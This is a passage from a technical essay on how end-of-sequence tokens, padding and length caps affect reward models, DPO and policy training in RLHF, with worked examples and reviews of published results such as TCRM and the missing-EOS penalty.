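The penalty for drifting from the starting model, often called the KL penalty, also accumulates with length, because the log-ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. In two runs that went wrong with Huang and colleagues' smallest model, this sum averaged about 50 and 85 per response. With their penalty coefficient β set to 0.05, the penalty reduced the total reward by roughly 2.5 and 4.3 points.

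A policy that has drifted from the starting model receives a larger penalty, on average, for a longer response, much like an agent with a negative reward per step. The size of the penalty depends on how far the policy has moved, and it is zero for a token if the policy and the starting model give that token the same probability. The penalty can make responses shorter or longer, but it doesn't come from the raters' comparisons and contains no information about what they preferred.

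Direct preference optimization (DPO) turns the same log-ratio into a learned reward. It trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model, by using

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

as the score in the Bradley-Terry loss, where π_ref is a fixed reference model, usually the starting one. *Se-DPO* (2026) notes that this score, too, is a sum with one term per token. If the response ended on its own, one of the terms belongs to the EOS token. Huang and colleagues found that DPO's implicit reward predicted raters' choices less accurately than ordinary reward models did. One reason they suggest is that DPO's loss applies to every token, while a reward model's loss applies only at the EOS token.

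Because the probabilities at each position must add up to 1, DPO can't give every possible token the same bonus, but it can still favour length by making the EOS token less likely. Suppose the reference model gives EOS a 10% chance at every position, and training lowers this to 5% while leaving the relative odds of all other tokens unchanged. Each token that continues the response then gains β log(0.95/0.90), or about 0.054β, and the EOS token loses β log 2, or about 0.69β. A response of 5 tokens plus EOS scores −0.42β, and one of 50 tokens plus EOS scores 2.01β. If a length cap cuts off the longer response just before its EOS token, it scores 2.70β, which is higher than the finished response even though a rater would have read the same text.

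Rafailov and colleagues prove that sums of this kind can represent any preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model over summed token rewards, but they assume that both responses end in a terminal state, where the expected future reward V is zero. If a response stops at some other state s_T, their equations give

sum of rewards = V(s_0) − V(s_T) + sum of β log-ratios.

The value of the starting state, V(s_0), cancels when DPO compares two responses to the same prompt. The value of the final state, V(s_T), does not cancel, and the DPO loss has no term for it. If the comparisons include responses truncated before an EOS token, the loss treats them as if they had terminated, which is the same mistake as treating an episode stopped by a time limit as if it had ended in a fall. Training can then make up for the missing term only by changing token probabilities.

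## What the end-of-sequence token can and cannot tell a reward model

DPO's score includes a term for the EOS token, whereas an ordinary reward model uses that token only as the place to read its score.

### From tokens to one score

Huang and colleagues add an EOS token to every response in their comparison data. They then use a separate padding token to bring each row, including the prompt, to 638 tokens.

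The network processes this row and produces a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers, at every position. In the usual kind of language model, each hidden state depends only on the token at its position and the tokens before it. The state at a response's last word is therefore the same whether or not an EOS token follows, while the state at the EOS token depends on the whole response and on the fact that it has ended.

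A linear head turns the hidden state h into a score:

r = w · h + b.

The head multiplies each number in h by a learned weight from w, sums the products and adds a constant b. The weights start out random. The program applies the head at every position but keeps only the value at the EOS token.

The head can be this simple because the hidden state can already contain whatever matters about the response. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares this design with implicit reward models such as DPO's, which compute the score from token probabilities. Even with the same data, loss and language model, implicit reward models rely more on superficial token-level cues and tend to generalise worse.

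### When both responses end in the same token

Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of s, which depends on the text, and a bonus g for having an EOS token. If responses A and B both have one, then

r_A − r_B = (s_A + g) − (s_B + g) = s_A − s_B.

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on this difference, so g has no effect on it. During training, the chosen response raises g and the rejected response lowers it by the same amount, so g keeps its initial value.

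Real networks don't split their scores so neatly, but the argument doesn't depend on such a split. If every response in the comparisons ends in an EOS token, the token's presence doesn't indicate which response was preferred.

If both responses in a pair have an EOS token, or neither does, g cancels. This holds even if a dataset contains both kinds of pair. The model can learn a value for g only from mixed pairs, in which just one response has an EOS token. Mixed pairs can arise when a program shortens long inputs and cuts off the EOS token.

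The position of a constant EOS token still gives the response's length, which may help predict the label. Length alone is a weak clue in the data of Huang and colleagues, where the median chosen response has 32 tokens and the median rejected one has 30. Length can also suggest that a response was truncated, because a response that hit a length cap is exactly as long as the cap allows, and few finished responses are.

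The hidden state also summarises the text before the EOS token. If a program adds an EOS token after "You're in a", the network can still detect that the sentence is incomplete, because it was first trained as a language model and learned where texts usually stop. This isn't leakage if the rater read the same broken sentence. If a length cap cuts a response right after a full stop and the program adds an EOS token, the input is identical to that of a response with the same text that ended on its own, so neither the reward model nor a rater could distinguish the two.

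A reward model trained only on full responses never learns to score a response without an EOS token. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that such a model may assign arbitrary scores to partial responses. The loss contains no partial responses, so two reward models can give every full response the same score but score all the partial ones differently. Huang and colleagues call the score of a response without an EOS token "undefined" and replace it with their missing-EOS penalty.

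The theorem concerns what the loss permits, and a trained network's scores for unfinished text are unlikely to be completely random. But the comparisons don't determine g, so its value depends on the network's starting weights and on side effects of training, much as the sign of the reward did in the EarlyTerm tasks. If an engineer compares the scores of a finished response and a capped one without an EOS token, g no longer cancels, so the reward model can favour one kind of ending even if its training data contained no leakage.

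### The scores before the EOS token

Huang and colleagues print the value at each token of one summary, which a small policy wrote and a small reward model scored. It ends as follows:

| Token | leave | me | alone | ? | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Change | | +0.70 | +2.10 | +2.07 | +0.41 |

Training fitted the head only to hidden states at the EOS token. The loss compares two responses at their EOS tokens, never two positions in the same response. The hidden state at "alone" mostly serves to predict the next token, and no training example corrected the value produced by multiplying that state by w. The rise in value toward the end of the summary therefore may not reflect a preference for finished text, even though it looks like one.

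The minus signs don't mean much either, because Huang and colleagues set the zero point using only the values at the EOS token.

The EOS token adds only 0.41, while "alone" and the question mark add about 2 each. The network may be responding to the end of the sentence, or the question mark may happen to produce a hidden state similar to the one at an EOS token. We can't distinguish these explanations using the five numbers.

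Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested how well the earlier values predict the final choice. He trained seven ordinary reward models, then compared the two responses in each pair using their values at the halfway point. The preferred response had the higher value in 48% to 60% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. At the EOS token, the same models were right 84% to 94% of the time. The two largest models did best at the halfway point, at 60%, so the earlier values are not pure noise.

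*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) seems to contradict this, but it provides little evidence about values at positions where the text hasn't ended. It used an ordinary reward model to score partial responses to 50 prompts and found that the correlation with the final score rose from 0.51 after the first block of tokens to 0.97 after the third. The reward model was built on DeBERTa, a network that reads text in both directions and takes its score from a marker at the start. DeBERTa's tokenizer also normally adds an end marker to whatever text it receives, so a partial response would have looked like a short complete one. Some correlation is also inevitable, because each partial response is part of the text that determines the final score, and that overlap is larger by the third block. The result suggests that a reward model can usefully score a short text presented as finished.

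### Training the earlier positions

Nikulkov's remedy, temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM), trains the value at every token to predict the final score. If r_k is the value after token k and r_K the value at the EOS token, the goal is

r_k = E[r_K | prompt and response up to token k],

the average final score over all the ways the response might continue. Reinforcement learning calls this a value function.

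TCRM keeps the Bradley-Terry loss and adds two penalties for each response:

lookahead = sum over k of (r_k − r_K)²

smoothness = sum over k of (r_{k−1} − r_k)².

The lookahead penalty pulls every earlier value towards the final score. If half the responses with a given opening get a final score of 2 and the other half get −1, the value that minimises the squared error is 0.5, the expected final score. The smoothness penalty pulls each value towards the next one, as in bootstrapping. Both penalties treat the later value as a fixed target, so training on them adjusts only the earlier value. Nikulkov gives the penalties small weights, 0.01 for lookahead and 0.1 for smoothness, because large ones make the final scores less accurate.

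He tested TCRM on a public dataset of about 80,000 comparisons, with a tenth held out. The table shows how often the preferred response had the higher value, for five of the seven models.

| Starting model | EOS token, ordinary | EOS token, TCRM | Halfway, ordinary | Halfway, TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 84.2% | 48.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 86.5% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
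| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 90.4% | 52.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 92.5% | 51.1% | 84.7% |

The abstract reports an improvement from 50% to 88.9%, but the model that reached 88.9% started at 60.1%. The method made little difference to the 1.7B model. A DPO-style reward model, where every token contributes to the loss, was right 74% to 80% of the time halfway through the response without any added penalty, but at the end it was 6 to 11 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary reward model.

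The values only approximate expected scores. TCRM underestimates good responses and overestimates bad ones early on, as any forecast must before the text that makes them good or bad has appeared. But the remaining error also correlates with the current value, which wouldn't happen if the model used all the information in the text so far.

The error doesn't fall to zero by the end of the text, because the value often jumps at the EOS token. Nikulkov regards this as expected, since until that token appears the response could still continue and add something right or wrong. If q is the probability that the response stops at this point, the value just before stopping should be

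V = q × r_stop + (1 − q) × r_continue,

where r_stop is the score if it stops now and r_continue the average score if it goes on. The jump at the EOS token is then

r_stop − V = (1 − q) × (r_stop − r_continue).

A bread recipe that has been going well rarely stops in the middle of a sentence, so the probability of stopping there, q, might be 0.01, with a reward of r_stop = −3 if it stops and r_continue = 2 if it continues. The expected value before stopping is 1.95, and an EOS token would lower it by 4.95. At the end of a complete recipe, q might be 0.9, with r_stop = 2 and r_continue = 1. The expected value is then 1.9, and an EOS token would raise it by only 0.1. A large change in value can thus be a correct response to the text ending.

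If a length cap stops the first recipe mid-sentence, an engineer could score it in two ways. The first is to use the value at the last token, 1.95, which is an estimate of how good the finished recipe would have been. This treats the cap as a time limit and bootstraps, as Pardo and colleagues recommend for a robot that could have kept hopping. The second is to add an EOS token, which gives −3. This treats the cap as a termination and comes closer to how a rater would judge half a recipe. The second score is appropriate if users will receive the truncated text.

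TCRM has no separate rule for capped responses, because Nikulkov assumes that the last token of every response is an EOS token. It does give unfinished text a meaningful score, because the lookahead penalty ties the values before the EOS token to the value at that token, so g is no longer arbitrary. But this score is a forecast learned from the continuations in TCRM's training data, and a policy under training may continue the text differently.

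This shift caused little trouble when Nikulkov used TCRM in PPO, which needs a value network anyway. Engineers often start that network as a copy of the reward model, and it then has to unlearn the meaningless early values, which took 20 to 30 training steps in his runs. Using a frozen TCRM as both reward model and value network cut peak memory by 27% and time per step by 19%, and a separate reward model gave the resulting responses similar scores. He had a language model judge the final responses only for another variant, which trains a small add-on to TCRM as the value network. That variant won 33.7% of comparisons and ordinary PPO won 34.3%, and each of the variant's training steps took 2% longer.

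Other methods define the score of an unfinished response differently. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* gives each partial response the label of the full one and trains on pairs of partial responses. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) also trains on partial responses but removes those whose scores are inconsistent with the scores of the full responses. If neither response in a pair has an EOS token, g cancels again, so such pairs don't determine how an unfinished response should compare with a finished one.

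*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) gives a partial response the score of its best possible completion. In the earlier example, where half the continuations score 2 and half score −1, this rule gives 2 and TCRM gives 0.5. The rule is useful for choosing the next token, but it would overrate a capped response from a policy that usually finishes badly.

### Reading the score at the wrong token

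All this assumes that the program reads the score at the position used in training. Many programs find the EOS token indirectly, by looking for the padding after it. A short script from vwxyzjn, the GitHub account that also hosts Huang and colleagues' code, finds the first padding token and takes the score one position earlier. It also hides all padding from the network.

If the programmer uses the EOS token as padding, the first token the script treats as padding is the response's own EOS token. The script then masks it and reads the score at the last token of the text. In the summary above, that would give 0.24, the score at the question mark, instead of 0.65.

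This does little harm if the reward model was also trained that way, because the head then learns to score from the last token of the text. The EOS token can't leak information, since it never reaches the network. The fault matters when training and later use follow different conventions, because the score then comes from a position where the loss was never applied. It is worse in a conversation where each earlier answer ends with an EOS token, because a program that searches for one from the beginning of the row would stop at the first answer and give every possible final response the same score.

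Padding on the left causes a similar fault. An older rule for finding the last real token counts the non-padding tokens and subtracts one. With 3 padding tokens on the left and 10 real ones, counting positions from zero, the last real token is at position 12, but the rule selects position 9. One model type in a widely used software library still followed this rule and returned wrong scores without an error message until Sun corrected it in *Fix left-padding token selection in `BioGptForSequenceClassification`*.

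An EOS token can also be missing or duplicated. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* shows a batch of five inputs. Truncation removed the EOS token from two of them, even though the programmer had turned on the setting that adds one. Those two inputs also each begin with two start-of-sequence tokens. A likely cause is that the chat template, which formats a conversation for the model, wrote one and the tokenizer added another.

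EOS tokens can be duplicated in the same way, and two at the end of every response would be as uninformative as one. But if the stored text of each finished response already includes its EOS token and a program then adds one to every response, finished responses end in two and capped responses in one. The reward model can then use the number of EOS tokens to detect which responses hit the cap, even though every response ends in an EOS token.

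Many chat models have one marker for the end of a turn and another for the end of a document. Huang and colleagues suspect that either would work, as long as every response ends with it. The policy and the reward model must use the same one. Otherwise, the program may read the score at a token where the head was never trained to give one, or treat a finished response as having no EOS token and apply the missing-EOS penalty.

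Huang and colleagues also mention a remark by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that OpenAI's newer GPT systems read the reward at a token reserved for that purpose. A reserved token lets the program read the reward at the same marker for every response, however the response ended. Engineers can then decide separately whether to include the policy's EOS token in the reward model's input.

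### Scoring special tokens directly

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten public reward models score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including special tokens that no rater would see.

In one model, built on Llama 3, the end-of-text marker ranked second, behind "LOVE". An answer consisting only of this marker looks blank to a reader, so it's hard to see how raters' preferences could explain its rank. But the same model's top twenty answers also included programming terms such as "InterruptedException", and none of the other nine models had an end marker in its top twenty. The rank could even result from a padding fault. If the model's settings used that marker as padding, a program that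 looks for the first padding token would have read the score at the token just before the answer.

Christian and colleagues also searched for longer answers with extreme scores. The start-of-sequence marker appeared in some of the lowest-scoring ones, at about −16, but always among fragments of computer code. A string of such fragments without the marker scored −17.

Christian and colleagues' results for ordinary words may be more relevant to g. Eight of the ten models gave more common words higher scores as answers to this question, and in five the effect remained after adjusting for how positive the words were. The researchers suspect that reward models inherit this effect from the language models they are built on. The difference in score between responses with and without an EOS token could be inherited in the same way, since comparisons in which every response has the token don't correct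 it.

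## Length caps in the comparison data and the reward model's input

A reward model can learn how a missing EOS token should affect the score only from pairs in which one response has the token and the other lacks it. A length cap creates such a pair when it truncates only one of the two responses. The truncated response also usually ends mid-sentence and is exactly as long as the cap allows. Truncation can happen either during generation, so that raters see the shortened version, or after rating, when a program shortens responses to fit the reward model's input.

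### What a reward model learns from mixed pairs

As a hypothetical example, suppose 10% of the pairs in a dataset are mixed, and raters prefer the complete response in 80% of those. In the other 90%, both responses are complete. To isolate the effect of the ending, suppose also that the reward model can detect only how a response ends, so it has to guess when both are complete.

Let g be the score of a complete response minus the score of a truncated one. Pairs of complete responses don't depend on g, and the average loss on the mixed pairs is

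L(g) = −0.8 log sigmoid(g) − 0.2 log sigmoid(−g).

The slope of this function is sigmoid(g) − 0.8, so the loss is lowest where sigmoid(g) = 0.8, which gives

g = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

This gap is large, given that the scores from Huang and colleagues' reward models had standard deviations of about 1.4 to 1.9, depending on model size.

The same cue improves accuracy only slightly. The reward model is right in 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 80% = 53% of all pairs, 3 percentage points better than guessing. A choice with 80–20 odds has 0.72 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss, so the cue supplies 0.28 bits per mixed pair, or 0.028 bits per comparison on average.

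If 1% of the pairs were mixed, the best value of g would still be 1.39, but accuracy would rise by only 0.3 points. The overall validation accuracy of Huang and colleagues' reward models varied by about that much between random seeds. In a dataset the size of Stiennon and colleagues', 1% would be roughly 650 pairs, enough to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.1. An engineer who monitors only accuracy could easily miss a cue that shifts the score of every truncated response by 1.39.

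A real network may not learn the whole gap in one pass over the data, and it can detect many other features of the responses. The loss also can't separate cues that always occur together. If every truncated response lacks an EOS token and ends in a broken sentence, the reward model could attach the 1.39 to the missing token, the broken sentence or a mixture of both. The difference matters when a cap later cuts a response right after a full stop, because that response lacks the token but doesn't end in a broken sentence.

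### Fair preference or artefact

We can't tell from the 80% figure why raters preferred the complete responses. In the earlier example, the wordy older model might have written the truncated response in every mixed pair. If raters also prefer the better newer model 70% of the time when both responses are complete, its general advantage is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, which leaves about 0.54 of the gap for the truncation itself.

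The 0.54 is a fair preference as far as raters saw that the answer was unfinished and minded. The 0.85 reflects a fair preference for better answers, but it becomes an artefact if the reward model attaches it to the ending. The pairs of complete responses push the network to look for the newer model's advantage in the text, and the better it succeeds, the less the ending has to explain. (The split is only approximate. The older model reaches the cap mostly on prompts that need long answers, and its disadvantage may be greater on those.)

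The same cap can cut off far more of one model's answers than another's. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (Žatuchin, 2026) examined answers to questions about brands and companies. In one subset, a cap of 1,024 tokens left 83.1% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers unfinished, compared with 2.2% of GPT-5.2's and 0.5% of Perplexity's. It also left 136 of GPT-5.2's answers empty, mainly on prompts that call for long answers. Nobody compared these answers for quality, but if raters had preferred GPT-5.2's for their content, unfinished endings would have correlated strongly with losing the comparison.

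Smaller models also differ in how often their answers are truncated. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), a generation limit truncated 18 of Mistral-7B's 100 answers to one set of trivia questions, but 5 of Llama-3-8B's and 4 of Gemma-2-9B's. Each model's truncated answers matched a maximum length specific to that model, so the exact length of a truncated answer could help identify which model wrote it.

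However, a reward model may not need the ending to recognise which system wrote an answer. Žatuchin trained a simple classifier on short sequences of characters to identify which of five systems wrote an answer. It was right 98.1% of the time with the full text and 97.8% of the time when he cut every answer to its first 800 characters. A classifier that used only 24 statistics about formatting reached 95.8%. If a reward model has learned to favour one system's answers, removing the truncated ones would probably not stop it.

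Raters' treatment of a truncated response also depends on their instructions. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) told raters that a 512-token limit may have cut some responses off mid-sentence, and asked them to accept such a response if the existing text was valid and on topic. Those raters were judging whether responses were valid, not which was better. If raters followed the same rule when comparing responses, truncation itself would not affect their choices, and any remaining correlation between endings and labels would have another cause.

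When language models do the rating, the effect of truncation varies with the model. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compared five LLM judges on 35 truncated and 365 complete answers from an AI dental hygiene coach. All five gave the truncated answers lower average scores for following instructions, but the drop ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. One judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored the truncated answers slightly higher for completeness, at 0.807 compared with 0.781. With so few truncated answers and no confidence intervals, that difference may be noise. Still, a reward model trained on such labels would learn a value of g that depends partly on which judge supplied them.

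### Giving every sample the same ending

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) avoided mixed pairs in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* by making every sample end the same way. In one task, a language model continued a book excerpt, and raters picked the happiest or most vividly descriptive of four continuations. The model generated 24 tokens each time, so most continuations would have stopped mid-sentence.

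They therefore used rejection sampling for the continuations that raters would see. They discarded any continuation without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, and cut the rest at that full stop. For summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, they required a line break between tokens 55 and 75 and cut there. They applied a similar cut to a baseline that copies an article's first three sentences, which occasionally left only two sentences.

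All four continuations in a comparison thus ended at a full stop, and their cut points differed by at most 8 tokens, or 20 for summaries. A missing EOS token or a length equal to the cap could not help the reward model predict the human's choice.

Ziegler and colleagues introduced the rule to make the raters' task easier, not to prevent leakage, and they call the full stop a "crude approximation" of the end of a sentence. One continuation they print ends at "I'm Detective Inspector Jones." with the quotation mark still open, so the rule may have cut the speech short. Raters could see the open quotation mark, though, and the rule applied to every sample in the same way.

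The rule also limits what the reward model can learn. If a continuation has a full stop at token 10 and its next sentence runs past token 24, raters never see it. The policy can still write such a continuation during training, and Ziegler and colleagues gave it a fixed score of −1. More importantly, the method suits short passages that can stop after almost any sentence. If an engineer cut a proof or a recipe at a full stop partway through, raters would be comparing fragments.

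### Capped responses in current datasets

Current datasets contain much longer responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset of 40,476 human-labelled comparisons. The responses come from 17 models, ranging from 2 billion to 340 billion parameters, and each comparison involves two different models. If a length cap stopped some of these models more often than others, how a response ends would correlate with which model wrote it, as in the example of the older and newer models.

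Raters had instructions to flag and skip any prompt that requires more than 2,000 words, such as a request for a 10,000-word essay. This removes many of the prompts most likely to reach a cap. If a response did break off, raters following the guidelines would mark it down for missing information and an unfinished task, so much of the penalty would be fair.

Raters could also mark a pair as "Neither response is valid", and Wang and colleagues removed every comparison with this label. But under the guidelines, the label applies only when both responses are unhelpful, so a comparison between a truncated response and a good one would normally stay in the dataset.

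Some cleaning procedures don't address truncation. *SP^2DPO* (2026) starts from 61,135 public comparisons and removes only 11 duplicates and 101 records with an empty prompt or response. Any truncated responses remain in the other 61,023.

In 90 of the records, one response was empty and the other was not, which makes these a small, separate set of mixed pairs. The empty response was rejected in 64 of them and, surprisingly, preferred in the other 26. A cap may have produced some of the empty responses, as it did for GPT-5.2, but a storage error would look the same.

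In other datasets, the label depends on the source instead of a rater's judgment. *Olmo 3* (2025) built comparisons for DPO by pairing responses from models of different reasoning ability, so that the chosen response shows better reasoning than the rejected one. Suppose, again with invented percentages, that a cap independently truncates 10% of the weaker model's responses and 2% of the stronger model's, and that these responses stay in the data. The weaker model's response is then the only truncated one in 9.8% of pairs, and the stronger model's in 1.8%. A Bradley-Terry model that saw only the endings would learn a gap of ln(9.8/1.8) ≈ 1.69 in favor of complete endings.

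The simplest safeguard is to record why each response stopped. The hallucination benchmark does this, although it labels factual errors rather than preferences. A generation limit truncated 258 of its 900 answers, and the published data mark these in a separate column and give every answer's length in tokens.

This information is hard to recover later from the text. Žatuchin counted an answer as complete if its last character closed a sentence, bracket, quotation or table row, or was an emoji. In one set of gift recommendations, 9.2% of Gemini's answers failed this test. Under a stricter version, which also counted answers ending in a colon or closing formatting marks as incomplete, 39.4% failed.

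### When the cap applies to the reward model's input

A reward model has its own length cap, which covers the prompt and response together. Suppose the cap is 512 tokens, the prompt has 400, and the two responses have 100 and 200, including their EOS tokens. The prompt fits with the shorter response, but with the longer one it exceeds the cap by 88 tokens. Right truncation removes the last 88 tokens of the longer response, including the EOS token, while left truncation removes the first 88 tokens of the prompt and leaves the response whole.

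Right truncation turns this into a mixed pair even though the rater read two complete responses. The missing EOS token now marks the longer response and may raise its score. If raters chose the longer response in 60% of such pairs, perhaps because it was more thorough, a reward model that saw only the endings would learn to score responses without an EOS token ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than responses with one. A cap on generation would usually have the opposite effect, because raters tend to dislike unfinished answers. In a dataset affected by both caps, the two effects could partly cancel, and the reward model would treat missing EOS tokens in a way that no rater intended.

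Left truncation keeps the EOS token and the end of the response, but it also treats the two responses unequally because it removes more of the prompt from the longer one's input. The reward model may then have too little of the question to determine whether that response answers it.

A user reported that RewardBench's software gave different accuracies for the same reward model and data depending on the batch size, the number of inputs processed at once. Accuracy was 42.9%, 47.6% and 48.0% for batch sizes of 1, 2 and 3. While investigating, the developers came across the batch of five inputs in which truncation removed two EOS tokens. Those inputs were for a different reward model.

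They switched truncation off and moved the padding to the left, but the variation remained. A stronger reward model, tested on 985 prompts, was right 76.4%, 77.1% and 77.6% of the time with batch sizes of 1, 5 and 20. Interconnects calls the truncation fault a "potential unrelated issue" and attributes much of the variation to numerical differences in how the models run.

The post doesn't isolate the effect of truncation because it changes truncation and padding together. Its before-and-after figures are also unclear. For the model in the complaint, one set of accuracies ranges from 46.5% to 47.9% over five batch sizes and another from 43.1% to 47.7% over two, but the post describes both sets as results without the changes.

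In a more controlled test, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023, *Everyone Deserves a Reward*) varied the side on which they truncated and padded the reward models' inputs. They trained the models, which were based on LLaMA-7B, on about 91,000 comparisons of helpful and harmless responses, with inputs capped at 512 tokens. They measured accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same data and on two other datasets, WebGPT and GPT-4-LLM.

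| Truncation | Padding | Helpful and harmless data | Other two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | Best | Best |
| Left | Left | Similar to best | Clearly worse than best |
| Right | Right | Worst | Slightly better than left–left on GPT-4-LLM |

Cheng and colleagues give these results as curves, not exact figures. For scale, their standard LLaMA run, which used the same training data and truncated on the left, was right on 73.0% of the helpful comparisons and 72.5% of the harmless ones.

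The first and last rows differ only in the side of truncation, so they are the cleanest comparison, and left truncation did better on every dataset. This isn't evidence that the missing EOS token made right truncation worse, because Cheng and colleagues normally read the score at the last token of the text instead of at an EOS token. In a separate test, this was clearly more accurate, which they attribute to LLaMA having had no EOS token in its original training. Right truncation would still have removed the end of long responses, so the score would have been read in the middle of a sentence.

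The test also doesn't measure leakage. If right truncation had created a cue that predicted the raters' choices, the held-out comparisons would probably have contained it too, which would have raised accuracy on them. Accuracy was lowest with right truncation, so any gain from such a cue was smaller than the loss caused by the truncation.

A 512-token cap would affect far more comparisons today. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average conversation before the response has 2,638 characters and the average response has 1,695. Together, they come to roughly 1,100 tokens, at about four characters per token.

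Engineers can avoid cutting responses by shortening the prompt or dropping long comparisons. Huang and colleagues shorten long Reddit posts by removing the last paragraph, which in one example reduces the prompt from 519 tokens to 449. Both summaries then get the same shortened prompt, and neither loses its ending. *ResponseRank* (2025) instead drops a comparison if either text exceeds 1,024 tokens, which removed 615 of 10,461 comparisons from the MultiPref dataset. This prevents the reward model's input cap from creating mixed pairs, but the reward model is not trained on long responses. Neither method helps if a cap had already truncated the responses when raters saw them.

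Another option is to cut both responses. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) kept the same fraction from the start of every response in several preference datasets and trained reward models on the shortened responses. On one dataset of 80,000 comparisons, accuracy on RewardBench was 75.9% with full responses, 75.9% with the first half, 76.4% with the first 40% and 69.9% with the first quarter. On another dataset, accuracy rose from 66.0% with full responses to 72.2% with the first half.

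Much of what predicts the label therefore seems to appear early in a response. Consistent with this, *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between a public reward model's scores for the first 100 tokens and its scores for the full responses, although some responses were shorter than 100 tokens and so had identical scores by definition. If the text near the end adds little, an engineer could truncate long responses without losing much accuracy, and would have little reason to check whether the reward model had learned to treat missing endings as a cue.

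RewardBench accuracy may also be a poor measure of what these models learned. Wang and colleagues point out that in its mathematics pairs, the chosen responses put the final answer in a box, while the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model can therefore pick the right response from formatting alone.

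## Length caps while the policy is being trained

Once the reward model is trained, the policy generates responses for it to score, and a length cap cuts some of them off. Raters usually don't read these responses, so nobody corrects a bad score, and engineers have to decide what reward a capped response should receive.

### One capped response, step by step

Suppose the policy writes four responses to a request for a bread recipe. Three end with an EOS token and score 1.5, 0.5 and −2. The fourth is cut off at the length cap after "leave the dough in a". The scoring program finds no EOS token, so it uses the value at the last token. The reward model's training loss never applied at such a position, so the value could be −4 or +4.

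Lambert describes the reward model's scores for responses cut off by the length cap as out of distribution, meaning that these responses differ from the texts the model trained on, and warns that the scores are unpredictable.

The effect on the policy is easiest to see in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO that needs no value network. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

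If the fourth recipe scores −4, the group's average is −1. Before the division, the four advantages are 2.5, 1.5, −1 and −3, so the policy learns to avoid responses like the fourth. If the fourth recipe scores +4 instead, the average is 1 and the advantages are 0.5, −0.5, −3 and 3. The policy then learns to favor the fourth recipe most, even though it breaks off mid-sentence, and the decent second recipe becomes less likely.

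Such errors may not average out over many responses, because a network tends to give similar texts similar scores. If a reward model overrates a response that breaks off in the middle of a long list, it will tend to overrate other responses that do the same, and the policy can learn to write more of them.

In Huang and colleagues' reward models, the values before the EOS token were almost always negative, so using them would usually have discouraged truncation. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a method that relies on this tendency to train reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The training program normally sends only the answer to the reward model, but if the working doesn't end properly, for instance because it reaches the cap of about 12,000 tokens, the program sends the whole unfinished response. The paper reports that such responses typically score low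 and attributes this to the reward model never having been trained on unfinished text.

That explanation is incomplete, since unfamiliar text could just as well receive a high score. The long stretches of working may also have scored low because they are poor answers to most questions. The low scores come from that particular reward model, so an engineer using a different one would have to check how it scores such text.

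### The missing-EOS penalty

When a response reaches the length cap without an EOS token, the usual remedy is to replace the reward model's score with a constant. Lambert recommends scoring only at the EOS token and penalizing the policy when it writes for too long without producing one.

An early version of this rule checked for a full stop, or a line break in summaries, instead of an EOS token. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed score of −1 to any response without one in the range where they cut samples for raters. This kept the policy's output in the format that raters had judged.

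Huang and colleagues call their version the "EOS trick". The policy samples 53 tokens for every summary, continuing past any EOS token. The program then replaces everything after the first EOS token with padding, and the reward model scores the result. If there is no EOS token, the program replaces the score with −1.

This gives every response a defined reward and encourages the policy to finish within the limit. Huang and colleagues suspect that Stiennon and colleagues did the same, because the older model's summaries always had fewer than 48 tokens and ended with an EOS token. This evidence is fairly weak, because that model had first learned to imitate human-written summaries of at most 48 tokens, and imitation alone could explain much of the behaviour.

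The 53-token cap is also much tighter than the reward model requires. It matches the longest human-written summary used for imitation, but responses in the comparison data have up to 169 tokens. A good 80-token summary would be cut off and get −1, although the reward model could have scored it in full. The −1 therefore enforces the task's length limit as well as replacing undefined scores.

Engineers set this penalty by hand, rather than having a reward model learn it from comparisons. The penalty can hide leakage. A reward model may have learned from mixed pairs to give lower scores to responses without an EOS token, but the program discards its scores for those responses. The learned gap therefore never affects the policy or appears in the rewards that engineers monitor. They would need to log the discarded scores as well to see it.

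The penalty also affects later reward models. If the policy learns from it to finish nearly every response, and engineers then collect new comparisons from that policy, few of the new pairs will contain one finished and one truncated response.

An engineer could also subtract a fixed amount from the reward model's value rather than replace it. Subtracting 1 in the recipe example would turn −4 into −5 and +4 into +3, so the reward would be as unpredictable as before. Lambert notes that popular open-source RLHF tools differ widely in their details, so a setting for missing EOS tokens may not do the same thing in each.

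### A constant on a changing scale

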